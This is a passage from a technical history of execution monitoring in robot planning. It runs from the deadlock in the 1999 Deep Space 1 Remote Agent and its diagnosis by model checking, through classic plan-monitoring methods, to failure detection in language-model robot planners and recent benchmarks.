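The comparison and the start of the wait were separate operations. If an event arrived in the brief gap between them, the first thread still began waiting for it, even though it had already happened. The second thread was waiting for the signal in step 3, so neither could continue. The programmers should have put the comparison and the wait in a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads cannot interrupt.

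People on the ground noticed the problem and diagnosed it. Remote Agent relied on the executive to check the rest of the spacecraft, and the executive had stopped. Remote Agent's records did help with the diagnosis. Bernard and colleagues write that the records let the team quickly rule out an abandoned plan or a single missing command. JPL's announcement goes further and credits Remote Agent with supplying the clues and a list of possible reasons for the bug.

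The team wrote a fix, but the mission managers decided not to install it because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock seemed very unlikely to recur. Instead they accepted a new six-hour scenario, which the team had designed and tested overnight in about ten hours. It ran on 21 May and covered the remaining objectives, including three of the four simulated faults.

A second unplanned problem occurred when Remote Agent tried to start the engine that day. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that supporting software failed to confirm a change in the engine's state, so Remote Agent correctly stopped the start-up sequence. The later validation report adds that a critical sensor value was lost somewhere between the flight software and Remote Agent, for reasons the team never determined, and Livingstone's estimate of the engine's state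 no longer matched its actual state. The mismatch was harmless. Resending the values at regular intervals would have prevented it, but the team had judged this outside the scope of the experiment.

The simulated faults differed from both of these problems because each one supplied false readings that Livingstone could compare with its predictions. In the deadlock, the executive missed an event that had occurred, and on 21 May a value never arrived. Remote Agent met all of its formal objectives, but these required it to demonstrate capabilities, such as replanning after a failure. Two short runs could not establish how reliable those capabilities were.

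In his talk *The Remote Agent Experiment*, Garret (2012), formerly Gat, calls the test a technological success but "a political disaster". This is one participant's opinion, given 13 years after the test.

### The same bug, two years earlier

JPL reports that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on the ground without seeing the deadlock. Such tests are poor at finding timing errors because the order in which threads run depends on small differences between computers. A model checker instead explores every possible order in a simplified version of the program.

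Havelund's group at NASA's Ames Research Center had used the model checker SPIN on part of the executive in April and May 1997. The group spent about 12 person-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model. SPIN then took at most 20 seconds to examine each version. The group checked that a task releases all its locks before it ends, and that if a locked property is lost, every task that depends on it stops. They found five errors, four of them caused by unexpected timing.

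One of the five was the same mistake that later stopped the executive in flight, but in the daemon that watched the property locks. The daemon could check the tables, find nothing wrong and decide to wait. If a property was lost between the check and the wait, the daemon missed it. In the kitchen example, the pan could tip over at that moment and the database could record the loss correctly, but the daemon would not compare the tables again until something else changed.

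In another error, the programmers made interrupted tasks release their locks but did not protect the release itself from interruption. If the daemon interrupted a task while it was releasing its lock, the task ended with the lock still in place. A lock on "camera is on" could then block a later task that needed the camera off.

The model left out much of the original program, and nobody had proved that the simplification preserved every error. But all the errors that SPIN found in the model were also in the Lisp code. The group did not check the rest of the executive, because it was evaluating the method and had neither the task nor the resources to validate Remote Agent. It could not have checked the code that failed in flight, because programmers wrote that code after the 1997 study ended.

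After the deadlock, the Remote Agent team gave Havelund's group the executive's source code without identifying the error. The group knew only that the failure involved communication between a planner process and an executive process. On Friday 21 May, some members began reading the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The others built a small Java model of those lines over the weekend. By Sunday they had found the deadlock using Java PathFinder, which translated the model for SPIN.

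The earlier study helped a good deal in getting this result quickly. Havelund and colleagues acknowledge that members of both groups recognized the pattern from 1997, which helped them decide where to look. The weekend's work shows that model checking can quickly confirm a well-founded suspicion. The 1997 study is better evidence that model checking can find errors nobody suspects, but it took months of labor and covered one part of the program.

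### Three models of one engine

Remote Agent's planner, executive and Livingstone used separate models of the spacecraft. The validation report shows that these models described the ion engine differently.

| Part of Remote Agent | States of the ion engine |
|---|---|
| Planner (short extract) | Standby, thrusting |
| Executive | Standby, starting up, thrusting, shutting down |
| Livingstone | Standby, start-up, steady thrusting, shutdown, beam out, controller hung, unknown |

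The planner's extract is probably simplified, since the team's tests of the planner accounted for start-up time. The models can differ without being wrong, because Livingstone needs a state for a hung controller, while the planner mainly needs the times when the engine can thrust. But if engineers learn that the engine behaves differently than they assumed, they have to correct every model this affects. If they miss one, the planner can plan something that the executive cannot do, or the executive can achieve a state that Livingstone diagnoses as a fault.

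Muscettola, Dorais and colleagues argue in *A Unified Approach to Model-Based Planning and Execution* that the modules of autonomous software in general often encode the same requirement in different forms, and that the difficulty of tracking discrepancies raises costs and reduces reliability. Muscettola and Dorais had both worked on Remote Agent. Its developers had divided into one team per program, so anyone who wanted a complete account of how Remote Agent commanded the camera had to ask three people. Bernard and colleagues suggest organizing future teams by spacecraft subsystem instead, so that one team would write all the models of attitude control, for example.

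Neither account of the flight attributes its two problems to disagreement between models. Separate models also helped during development. When the team learned the details of the flight software in early 1999, most of the resulting changes were to the executive, not to the planner's more abstract model.

### Sharing a model and merging layers

NASA Ames developed IDEA, the Intelligent Distributed Execution Architecture, to address the problem. It replaces separate planning and execution programs with planners that all use one model and one record of the past, present and future. A deliberative planner plans far ahead, while a reactive planner selects the current action. If IDEA ran the kitchen robot, the plan would include "pan contains water" until the burner step. A report that the pan was empty would enter the same record and contradict the plan, so nobody would have to write a matching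 success test in another language.

This replaces the sequencer with a planner, which has to finish before the next action is due. Remote Agent's planner took most of an hour or longer, so it would have been too slow. A reactive planner has to limit its search, usually by looking only a short way ahead, so it may choose a repair that causes problems later.

A shared model also removes one chance of catching a mistake. If the model wrongly predicts that the pan will stay full, the planner will rely on that prediction, and the part that checks the plan may not catch the error. But Livingstone already used one model for both diagnosis and repair, and Bernard and colleagues consider this a strength because each use also tested the model.

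In *The CLARAty Architecture for Robotic Autonomy*, Volpe, Nesnas and colleagues present JPL's Coupled Layer Architecture for Robotic Autonomy (CLARAty) as a two-layer modification of the usual three-layer design, intended to connect autonomy and control more closely. *Decision-Making in a Robotic Architecture for Autonomy* (Estlin, Volpe and colleagues, 2001) explains that the upper Decision Layer creates plans of robot commands, and the lower Functional Layer provides the robot's standard capabilities and connects to its hardware. The Decision Layer also handles execution. A planner with direct access to the lower layer can query it for information, such as how long a drive will take, instead of storing a separate estimate that may become outdated.

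An early version of the Decision Layer merged two layers but kept their models separate. It combined an existing planner, CASPER, with TDL, an executive language that Simmons had developed after TCA. Each described activities in its own way, so programmers had to keep the two descriptions consistent. The boundary with the Functional Layer also needed work, and a later NASA technical brief, *Improved CLARAty Functional-Layer/Decision-Layer Interface*, describes new software for communication across it.

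## Deriving expectations from the plan and watching conditions between steps, 1986–2015

In the layered systems, programmers chose what the robot should check, so a spill went undetected unless they had thought of spills. Other researchers tried to have software derive the checks from the plan. Shakey's kernels had already identified the statements that a plan depended on, but PLANEX only looked them up in its model. It could not request a camera picture or predict what the picture should show.

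### Perception requests

In *Generating Perception Requests and Expectations to Verify the Execution of Plans*, Doyle, Atkinson and Doshi (1986) of JPL described a program that takes a finished plan, inserts instructions to use a sensor at certain points, and generates the values the sensor should return. They called the instructions perception requests and the program GRIPE, for Generator of Requests Involving Perception and Expectations.

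For example, a program of this kind would use four steps to handle the action of gripping a pan, whose effect is "robot holds the pan".

1. Select the effect as worth checking.
2. Choose a sensor that can confirm it, such as a force sensor in the fingers, and insert a request to read that sensor after the gripper closes.
3. Generate the expected force from a description of the pan and the grip.
4. Compare the actual reading with the expected one when the robot carries out the plan.

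The third step needs a physical model, because no single force reading confirms a secure grip on every object. Doyle, in *Causal Simulation and Sensor Planning in Predictive Monitoring*, points out that the right reading depends on how the gripper holds the object and on the object's properties. An iron pan needs a firmer squeeze than a plastic bowl, so a force that confirms a grip on the bowl could indicate that a grip on the pan is about to fail.

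A robot cannot check every condition in its plan. Fritz lists four criteria that Doyle and colleagues proposed for choosing which ones to check: how uncertain the condition is, whether later actions depend on it, how important it is, and how easily the robot could recover if it were false. He doubts that their program was significant, but credits them with asking which properties to monitor, a question he thought still had no satisfactory answer in 2005.

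Most later researchers focused on whether the remaining actions depend on a condition. Fritz shows that this criterion and Shakey's kernels both come from regression, which means working backward from the goal through the remaining actions to find what must be true now. Neither the Shakey group nor the GRIPE group seems to have made this connection. The connection matters because regression also works for actions that STRIPS could not describe, such as those whose effects depend on the circumstances.

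Looking is also an action, because the robot has to point its camera at the pan to see into it, and perhaps stop moving. Fritz reports that David Musliner and colleagues argued in 1991 that planners should therefore describe sensing actions with their own preconditions, effects and durations. Their planner inserted a verification action wherever one step produced a condition that a later step needed, and this action monitored the condition for the whole interval between the two steps.

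### PREMON and the moving alarm

JPL's work on robot plans led to PREMON, a monitor for complicated machines. Engineers usually give each sensor fixed alarm limits, which work badly on a machine with several operating modes. Doyle's example is a spacecraft passing in and out of the Earth's shadow. A temperature that is normal in sunlight may indicate a fault in shadow, so narrow limits cause false alarms and wide ones miss faults. PREMON was meant to adjust the limits by simulating what the machine should be doing at each moment.

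The design has three parts, but only the simulator existed when *Predictive Monitoring Research* (Doyle, Sellers and Atkinson, 1987) summarized the project that December. The simulator represents a machine as quantities, such as temperatures, and mechanisms, such as heat flow, through which a change in one quantity causes a change in another. In one example, a chiller connected to a mirror by a pipe starts to cool at time 60. The pipe's length and the mechanism's speed give a delay of 10, so the simulator predicts that the mirror will start to cool at time 70.

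The second part, the sensor planner, decides which predictions to check. For each event, it counts the other events that cause it or result from it, then assigns sensors to the events with the highest counts. The third part compares readings with predictions, raises alarms, and returns the latest readings to the simulator for the next cycle.

Doyle applied the simulator and the sensor planner to a cooling circuit in a JPL vacuum chamber for testing spacecraft. The sensor planner ranked gas flow at the fan as the most critical event, which makes sense because nothing else happens in the circuit if the fan stops. He gives no figures for faults detected or false alarms.

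He thought the same ranking would suit robot plans. A robot about to use a tool for a long series of movements should check its grip carefully, perhaps with several sensors, while a large arm movement beforehand needs only a quick check. Side effects might need no check. But the count measures how many connections an event has in the model, which is a poor guide to how much damage it can do. A puddle on the kitchen floor can be dangerous even if it causes nothing else in the model.

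Doyle also left open when to check a condition that one action produces and another uses much later.

### Guarding an effect until a later step needs it

Reece and Tate (1994), in *Synthesizing Protection Monitors from Causal Structure*, proposed protection monitors for plans in which days can pass between the step that produces an effect and the step that needs it. The monitors watch the effect throughout that interval. A robot that checks preconditions only when a step is due may learn of a loss that happened days earlier only when there is no time left to repair it.

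The software that carries out the plan, which Reece and Tate call the execution agent, builds one monitor from each record in the plan's causal structure. The planner already keeps these records to prevent its steps from interfering with each other. For the water-heating plan, one record would contain the condition "pan contains water", the step that supplies it (filling the pan) and the step that requires it (turning on the burner). The monitor is inactive at first, becomes active when the plan reaches the interval between those two steps, and expires when the interval ends.

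Whenever new information enters its model of the world, the execution agent compares it with the active monitors. If the model now lists the pan as empty, the agent first checks two possible explanations. Another step that supplies water may still be due, in which case it is too early to treat the mismatch as a problem. Or the filling step may have failed, which a different component handles. If neither is true, something in the kitchen has undone the effect of the filling step, and the agent can respond in three ways.

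- It can run another action that restores the condition, such as refilling the pan, if it can work out that this will not upset the rest of the plan.
- It can ask the planner for a repair while there is still time.
- It can abandon the plan if the burner step is due too soon for the planner to help.

McDermott's protections also guarded a condition over time, but they had to be part of the robot's program, with a register and a repair for each. Reece and Tate derived their monitors automatically from the planner's records. These records can also cover effects that are needed after the plan ends. If the planner has authority to carry out only the first phase of an operation, it can send records for effects that a later phase will need, and the execution agent will guard those effects until then.

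The monitors do no sensing. Reece and Tate say that running them therefore takes no extra resources, but their reliability depends on the information that reaches the model. A robot that never weighs the pan or looks into it will still have "pan contains water" in its model when it reaches the stove, and the monitor will not trigger. Reece and Tate were working on an execution agent that would do its own sensing, and wondered whether early detection would be worth the effort. Their paper reports no trials.

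### Monitoring the reasons for a plan

A protection monitor covers only the plan the robot has adopted. Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998), in *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, also tracked the conditions that led a planner to reject other plans. They focused mainly on plans that take hours or days to make, such as those for a large military operation, because the world can change before the planner has finished.

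Suppose the kitchen robot's planner preferred an electric kettle but began planning to use a pan because the kettle was missing. A plan-based monitor checks conditions of the chosen plan, such as whether the burner works. An alternative-based monitor checks whether the kettle is in the kitchen. If somebody brings the kettle back, this monitor fires and the planner can reconsider. PLANEX would not have checked for the kettle, because no kernel of the pan plan includes it.

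Veloso and colleagues matched each kind of change to possible revisions.

| Change in the world | Possible revision |
|---|---|
| A precondition that was true becomes false | Add steps to achieve it, or switch to an alternative |
| A precondition that the plan was going to achieve becomes true | Cut the steps that would have achieved it |
| A condition beyond the planner's control becomes false, such as clear weather for a landing | Switch to an alternative |
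| A group of objects that the plan must deal with grows, such as packages to load | Add steps for the new members, or switch |
| The group shrinks | Cut the steps for the missing members |
| A rejected alternative becomes possible or easier | Switch to it |

They added the monitors to a planner called Prodigy and ran what they called preliminary experiments. In one, the planner had to build a chain of 1 to 30 steps, each supplying something the next one needed. After 0, 10 or 20 planning steps, they made two new facts true, so that a single step could reach the goal. With monitors, Prodigy switched to the short plan and finished sooner, although it saved less time when the change came later. In another, they removed a condition that no action could restore. The planner produced a faulty plan without monitoring, but found a correct plan of the same length with it.

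These results show that the mechanism works when a relevant change occurs, but the experimenters chose the changes, and sensing required almost no resources. The group had not yet developed a method for deciding whether to act when a monitor fires. For example, if the kettle becomes available again when the water in the pan is nearly boiling, the robot should ignore the kettle. Fritz's more fundamental objection is that the method assumes a planner can judge an alternative without working it out in detail, and that the quality of a plan depends only on its actions and not on the situations it passes through.

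Fritz and his colleagues had worked on another kind of reason that preconditions leave out. In Fritz's example, an agent has to fell a tree and carry it home, under doctor's orders to rest whenever it is very tired. The planner expects the agent to be tired after three chops, so it plans three chops, a rest, two more chops and the walk home. If the agent is already tired after two, it can still make the third chop, so checking preconditions reveals no problem. But the plan now breaks the doctor's rule, and the agent will faint. Their method puts a marker, "not tired", before each chop and discards the plan if a marker is false. They used it in robot soccer tournaments, including the world championships of 2003 and 2004. The software tests each marker only when it reaches it, so it cannot warn of a later failure.

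### An oven as evidence of a kitchen

Some effects are hard to observe. Driving to the kitchen should make "robot is in the kitchen" true, but no ordinary sensor detects that directly. Firby's robot used a memory rule to infer which room it had entered, so it could not discover that it had used the wrong door.

Bouguerra, Karlsson and Saffiotti (2008) used general knowledge to supply the missing evidence. A kitchen should contain an oven, so a robot that has just driven into a kitchen should be able to find one. They call this an implicit expectation because it follows from the driving action's effect and facts about kitchens, although the action's description doesn't mention ovens. If the robot finds a bed instead, it is probably in the wrong room.

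They built two versions and tested both in simulation and on real robots. The "crisp" version assumes that actions have fixed effects and that sensing is reliable, and it uses LOOM, a standard knowledge representation system, for inference. The probabilistic version allows for uncertainty in action effects, sensing and the state of the world.

An invented example shows why the probabilities matter. Suppose the robot is in the kitchen with a probability of 80%, and otherwise in the living room. Its vision software detects an oven on 90% of visits to the kitchen, and wrongly detects one on 5% of visits to the living room. If it detects an oven, Bayes' rule gives

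P(kitchen | oven) = (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05) ≈ 0.99

If the robot detects no oven, the probability that it is in the kitchen falls to about 30%. But if its camera has covered only half the room, so that the chance of detecting a kitchen's oven is 45%, the probability falls only to about 70%. The robot should then look at the other half before planning a way back.

This method also addresses a weakness of the docking example in 3T, where three tests all relied on one contact switch. Wheel measurements and the sight of an oven can both be wrong, but they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. However, the method requires somebody to write down what kitchens contain, and an expectation that every kitchen has an oven will be wrong for those with only a microwave.

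In *Planning Domain + Execution Semantics*, Konečný, Stock and colleagues similarly argue for a separate execution model to detect failures early. The model contains knowledge about causes, timing and categories that planners leave out. In more recent work on such knowledge, *Ontological framework for high-level task replanning for autonomous robotic systems*, Bernardo, Sousa and Gonçalves (2025) apply ontologies, which are structured descriptions of the things in a domain and how they are related, to replanning.

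A robot can also deal with an effect it cannot observe by waiting. In *Monitoring the Execution of a Multi-Agent Plan*, Micalizio and Torasso leave the outcome of such an action pending until the results of certain later actions settle it. For example, if the kitchen robot can't see clear water in a shiny pan, it could wait to judge whether the filling step succeeded until it lifts the pan and feels the weight. Micalizio and Torasso identify conditions under which later results settle the outcome within a limited time.

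### Detecting failures from patterns and statistics

All of these methods compare a prediction with an observation. The monitors in Pettersson's thesis, *Model-free execution monitoring in behavior-based mobile robotics*, instead use pattern recognition to classify the robot's observed behaviour as normal or faulty, without first predicting it.

A classifier trained on examples of smooth driving and of shuffling could detect when Firby's robot is shuffling back and forth in front of a step, without needing a formula for progress. Pettersson compared several techniques in simulations of a robot navigating indoors and tested the approach on a real robot in an office. He found that a monitor trained in simulation could work on the real robot, which is useful because collecting examples of failure on a physical robot is slow and can damage it.

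The classifier monitors how the robot behaves, so it can miss an error when the robot moves normally but goes to the wrong place. For example, driving smoothly into the bathroom looks much the same as driving smoothly into the kitchen. Another part of the system has to check whether the robot has arrived at the right place.

Mendoza, Veloso and Simmons (2015), in *Plan execution monitoring through detection of unmet expectations about action outcomes*, returned to predictions but treated them as probabilities to test over many attempts. In robot soccer, one failed pass is weak evidence that the model is wrong, because even a good model predicts that some passes will fail. Their monitor looks for situations where the results differ from the prediction by a statistically significant amount, then corrects the model for those situations. They applied it to predictions of how well unfamiliar opponents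 would intercept passes.

Suppose the model predicts that 70% of passes will succeed, and only 4 out of 10 do. If the model were right, a result that bad or worse would occur about 5% of the time. That seems like fair evidence against the model when the monitor examines one situation. A monitor that examines 20 would find about one such result by chance even if the model were right, so it needs a stricter standard or more passes.

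The approach can find errors that no single attempt would reveal, such as a tap that delivers slightly less water than the robot's model predicts, but it does not help with a failure the first time it happens, such as a spilled pan.

### How often to look

Monitoring takes time that the robot could spend on something else. Cohen, Lesser and Hart, in *Intelligent, Real-time Problem Solving*, studied this tradeoff with Phoenix, a program that directed bulldozers to contain simulated forest fires. Its planner had to share one processor between planning, communicating and monitoring. Checking too rarely let fires spread, but checking too often left less time for fighting them. Members of the group tried to bound the interval between checks using the average and maximum rates at which conditions could change.

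A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Let *c* be the cost of a look, *λ* the average number of failures per second, and *w* the cost of each second that a failure goes undetected. A robot that looks every *T* seconds pays *c/T* per second for looking. If failures are rare, each one goes undetected for about *T*/2 seconds on average, which adds *λwT*/2. The total is lowest when

T = √(2c / λw)

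If a look takes one second, a spill happens once every 1,000 seconds on average, and each second a spill goes undetected wastes one second of work, the best interval between looks is about 45 seconds. The walk to the stove is shorter than that, so the robot may as well look once, just before lighting the burner. But if it already measures the load on its wrist to keep the pan steady, one more comparison takes almost no extra time, and it can check continuously. Careful scheduling matters most for conditions that take effort to observe and must last a long time.

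The Phoenix group also developed envelopes, which compare a plan's actual progress with its expected progress. If a robot should cross the kitchen in 20 seconds and has covered only a tenth of the distance after 10, an envelope can warn of failure immediately, whereas Firby's method would wait for a timeout to expire. The warning may be wrong, since the robot might have been waiting for someone to pass. Cohen and colleagues report good performance from hand-built envelopes. They also derived a way to build envelopes automatically that weighs the benefit of an early warning against the harm of a false one.

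They could calculate the best monitoring rule exactly for a task with a deadline if they knew how long the task might take, what it costs to run and what it earns if it finishes on time. The calculation uses dynamic programming, which works backward from the deadline to find the best decision at every earlier point. Without those figures, a program could learn the rule by trial and error. Fritz considered learning unsuitable for his purpose because he wanted a monitor that works the first time a robot carries out a plan.

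An accurate warning can also come too early. In *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, Boutilier objects to replanning as soon as a precondition fails, because the failure may be temporary. For example, a driver probably has no reason to change route because of a traffic jam several hours ahead.

False alarms can outnumber real ones if failures are rare. Suppose a robot spills water on one trip in 100, and its monitor detects every spill but also raises an alarm on 5% of the other trips. In 100 trips it raises about six alarms, five of them false. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2003) cites a study of a children's intensive care unit in which 86% of alarms were false, and warns that users soon ignore a system that gives so many false ones.

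Wilkins, who had earlier written SIPE, and his colleagues built software assistants for people supervising soldiers, vehicles and robots. The software estimates each alert's value to the user before issuing it, which helps prevent a cascade of messages when, for instance, a vehicle falls further behind schedule. Experts judged fewer than 10% of the alerts to be unwanted. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 86% from the hospital, since an alert can be unwanted without being false. Still, it suggests that a monitor can use the plan to leave out much of what its user doesn't need.

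### Which methods would detect the running tap

In the running-tap example, the handle sticks, the robot carries the pan away, and the water boils as planned. Protection monitors would not detect the problem, because no step needs "tap is off", so the planner has no record of it. Rationale-based monitors would not detect it either, unless the tap had influenced one of the planner's choices. GRIPE might do better if the description of some action included the state of the tap. No later action depends on that state, but it is uncertain whether a stiff handle will turn, and a flood is important, so two of the four criteria would favour a check.

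A designer could add "tap is off" to the goal and a step that closes the tap to the plan. GRIPE could then add a check of the tap after that step, which would reveal the stuck handle. Another component, not a protection monitor, would have to deal with the stuck handle, because the step that should have made the condition true had failed. The monitor would be useful if the tap closed properly and somebody turned it on again a minute later, a case that Firby's package missed. The robot would still need a sensor reading to update its model.

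With a causal model of the sink, PREMON's simulator could predict that turning the handle stops the flow, and a flow sensor would show that the water was still running. But almost nothing else in the plan depends on the flow stopping, so the sensor planner would rank that event low and might not check it.

General knowledge of kitchens is more promising, since "a tap that nobody is using should be off" is the same kind of fact as "a kitchen contains an oven". But Bouguerra and colleagues derive their expectations from the actions in the plan, and a running tap doesn't indicate that the robot has failed to reach the stove. The designer would have to attach the rule to the action of leaving the sink and have the robot check the tap before it goes. Atkinson had set out JPL's research plans in *Telerobot Task Planning and Reasoning*, which listed recognizing unanticipated events as a separate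 capability from checking intended effects.

The statistical method of Mendoza and colleagues would detect no fault as long as the measured outcome was boiling water. If the model also predicted how much water each pan should use, a meter might reveal the problem after several runs. Pettersson's navigation monitors would presumably classify the drive to the stove as normal. A similar monitor with a microphone, trained on quiet trips and set to treat unfamiliar patterns as faults, could detect the tap on the first run without a hand-written rule about taps, but it would probably raise an alarm about the dishwasher too.

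## How language-model planners check the effects of their steps, 2022–2026

A rule such as "a tap that nobody is using should be off" would reveal the running tap, but in the earlier systems a person had to write such rules. Large language models have learned many of them from their training text. In 2022, researchers began to use these models as robot planners. Given an instruction such as "heat some water", the language model chooses steps from a list of the robot's skills. Many of these skills are neural networks trained on demonstrations or by trial and error.

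A language model's plan is usually a list of sentences, without the recorded preconditions and effects that kernels and protection monitors relied on. For example, "Carry the pan to the stove, then turn on the burner" does not include the condition that the burner step needs water in the pan, so software cannot look it up. A separate detector, or the language model itself, has to supply that condition.

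### Choosing a step without checking the last one

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, describe SayCan, a planner for a mobile robot in an office kitchen. Before each step, SayCan scores every available skill:

score = p(the skill is a useful next step) × p(the skill will succeed from here)

SayCan chooses each step by scoring the robot's skills. A language model estimates how useful each skill would be, given the instruction and the steps so far. A value function, a neural network trained by trial and error, estimates each skill's chance of success from the current camera image. The robot runs the skill with the highest combined score, and SayCan adds that skill's description to the text before scoring again. The process ends when "done" scores highest.

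SayCan's value function works as a learned precondition. "Pick up the apple" scores low when no apple is in view, without a hand-written rule about apples. But SayCan doesn't test whether a skill succeeded, and it adds each skill it runs to the language model's prompt as a step whether or not it worked. If the pan slips out of the gripper, the prompt still lists "pick up the pan" as the latest step, so the language model gives a high score to carrying the pan to the tap. The value function may give carrying a low score because the gripper is empty, but that reason isn't added to the prompt.

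Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that SayCan may lack the feedback it needs when a skill fails or the surroundings change. In a test of drawer tasks, SayCan planned correctly for all 21 instructions, but the robot completed only 33% of them because skills failed.

In *Inner Monologue* (2022), Huang, Xia and colleagues used an image classifier to judge whether each skill had worked, and added the result to the language model's prompt before the model chose the next step. In one version, people also listed the objects in view. The group ran 120 trials in a kitchen, and in some of them a person deliberately made skills fail.

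| Tasks completed | SayCan | With success reports | With success reports and object lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trials | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |
| Drawer tasks with disturbances | 0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| Moving and handling objects, with disturbances | 0% | 25% | 75% |

This is close to Firby's interpreter, except that a language model can suggest a method that no programmer put in a library. In one run, the robot could not lift a purple block. After a person said the block was too heavy, the language model proposed looking for a lighter one. The hint mattered because the success detector reported only success or failure, whereas Firby's eight end states gave the sequencer more information.

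When the detector missed a success, the robot repeated a finished step, and when it missed a failure, the planner continued as if the step had succeeded. Sometimes the language model ignored correct feedback and chose skills for objects that were not there.

### Conditions written before the step

Inner Monologue checked a skill only after it had ended, so a robot that spilled its water on the way to the stove would not detect the spill until it arrived. DoReMi, which Yanjiang Guo and colleagues introduced in 2023, checked skills as they ran. A language model wrote conditions that should hold during a skill, such as "the robot is holding the pan", and a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, frequently answered questions about whether they held.

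*Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) replaced the repeated questions with a short program. In one example, a robot has to move a pan of bread to a stove without letting the bread fall out.

1. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, receives the instruction and pictures from two cameras. It chooses the next sub-goal and writes two lists of conditions. During the move, the robot must hold the handle, the bread must stay in the pan and the pan must stay level. At the end, the pan must be above the stove.
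2. Another model finds the relevant parts of the picture and reduces them to points, lines and surfaces in three dimensions.
3. GPT-4o writes code that tests the conditions with arithmetic on those positions. For example, the code might allow the pan to tilt by up to 15 degrees.
4. Tracking software follows the points while the robot moves, and the code runs continuously. If a condition fails, the robot stops and GPT-4o receives the reason.

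GPT-4o declares a step's effects before the robot acts, as engineers did in older systems, and adds conditions that must hold during the step. It can write a condition about bread in a pan that no engineer foresaw, but nothing guarantees that its list is complete or its numbers are right. If the pan were 20 cm across and held water to 2 cm below the rim instead of bread, the water would start to run over the edge at a tilt of about 11 degrees, so a monitor with a 15-degree tolerance would allow a spill.

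Zhou and colleagues tested the method in three simulators and on a real arm with a robotic hand. In one simulation, a suction cup had to stack blocks in order but had a 30% chance of dropping its block at each step.

| Monitor | Stacks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | – |
| Inner Monologue | 75% | 42.8 s |
| DoReMi | 77% | 34.2 s |
| Code-as-Monitor | 88% | 25.4 s |

Some of DoReMi's problems came from false alarms. After the robot put a green block on a red one, the vision-language model wrongly judged that the green block was missing, and the robot repeated the step. A poor monitor can also be worse than none. In a tea-pouring task, the robot succeeded in 7 of 40 trials without a monitor, none with DoReMi and 16 with Code-as-Monitor. The group attributes DoReMi's result to the difficulty of judging a teapot's tilt from a single image.

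In tests on the real arm, people moved or removed objects while the robot was handling them. Code-as-Monitor completed about 95% of these simple tasks and DoReMi about 74%. The gap was widest when a person took a transparent object out of the robot's hand, where Code-as-Monitor completed 90% and DoReMi 60%. This result is encouraging for monitoring clear water in a shiny pan, although tracking a transparent object is easier than finding the surface of the water inside one.

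These figures measure completed tasks, not detected failures. Zhou and colleagues declined to report a detection rate, arguing that the measure does not apply to code that runs continuously. That argument is unconvincing because they introduced the disturbances themselves and could have counted how many the code caught, how late it caught them, and how often it stopped the robot for no reason.

### Preparing for failures as well as successes

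When Code-as-Monitor detects a problem, it must query GPT-4o again before the robot can continue. *From Reaction to Anticipation* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentChord, which plans recoveries in advance. A model lays out the task as a graph of sub-goals, then lists the likely failures for each move between them, with a measurable sign and a recovery for each failure. For pouring water into a cup, the list includes a shifted cup, a tilted cup and a bottle that the gripper has not fully grasped.

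Each warning sign becomes a function whose value becomes positive when something is wrong. The robot switches to the prepared recovery only if that value stays above a margin for several readings in a row. This filters out brief sensor noise but slightly delays every real alarm.

Xu and colleagues compared five systems on a two-armed robot, with GPT-5 as the language model in all of them. Each system attempted six tasks 20 times, and a person interfered once or twice in every trial.

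| System | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Inner Monologue | 59.2% | – |
| ReKep, which backs up to an earlier step after a failure | 65.0% | 107.1 s |
| DoReMi | 66.7% | 143.5 s |
| Code-as-Monitor | 72.5% | 130.9 s |
| AgentChord | 77.5% | 92.2 s |

AgentChord completed only 6 more trials out of 120 than Code-as-Monitor, a difference that could easily be chance. Its advantage in speed is clearer. DoReMi was much closer to Code-as-Monitor here than in the earlier tests, perhaps because GPT-5 judges images better or because the tasks were different. In simulation, where the software received the true positions of all objects, AgentChord completed 99% of its tasks.

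Its failures on the real robot show two ways that conditions written by a model can go wrong. Sometimes the list of conditions was incomplete. When a block moved unexpectedly as one arm passed it to the other, the system did not infer that the receiving arm should back off, open its gripper and start again. In other cases the model chose a poor test for the right condition. To check that the robot was holding an object, it measured the distance between the object and the gripper, which depends on noisy camera data. Measuring how far the gripper was open would have been more reliable. Doyle's group had treated the choice of sensor as a separate step in 1986, and a language model still has to get that step right.

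To catch failures not on the list, Xu and colleagues suggest having a vision-language model check the result at the end of each sub-goal or when time runs out. Firby had also used a time limit when he had no better check.

### How often the judge is right

The main measure for all of these systems is task success, which depends on the robot's skills as well as its monitor. Other researchers have tested the monitor alone by showing a model a recording and asking it whether the robot succeeded.

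Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning*, trained a model, ARMOR, to detect robot failures and explain them. It revises its answers over several rounds, makes several attempts in parallel, and keeps the one with the least uncertainty. ARMOR correctly judged 92% and 99% of the recordings in two simulated sets, where researchers had caused the failures by disturbing scripted movements. It correctly judged about 73% in two sets of recordings from real warehouses.

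Revision, in which the model rereads its answer without new evidence about the pan, mainly improved the explanations. On one simulated set, a version with the same structure but no revision reached 90% accuracy and an explanation score of 0.46, while the full system reached 92% and 0.72.

The delay is a problem when checking a step while the robot carries it out. On eight data-center processors, the underlying model took 8 seconds per judgement, or 11 with three rounds of revision. If the walk to the stove takes 20 seconds, the robot would be more than halfway there before the system detected a spill at the sink.

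Accuracy combines two kinds of error, missed failures and false alarms, that have different consequences for a robot. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources and tested 13 detectors. It used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failed attempts and the share of successful attempts that a detector classifies correctly. A detector that gives the same answer every time scores 0.50.

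The best detector, the 2025 model Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, and newer models may do better. Detectors did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but badly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. None scored above 0.60 on a set of assembly tasks.

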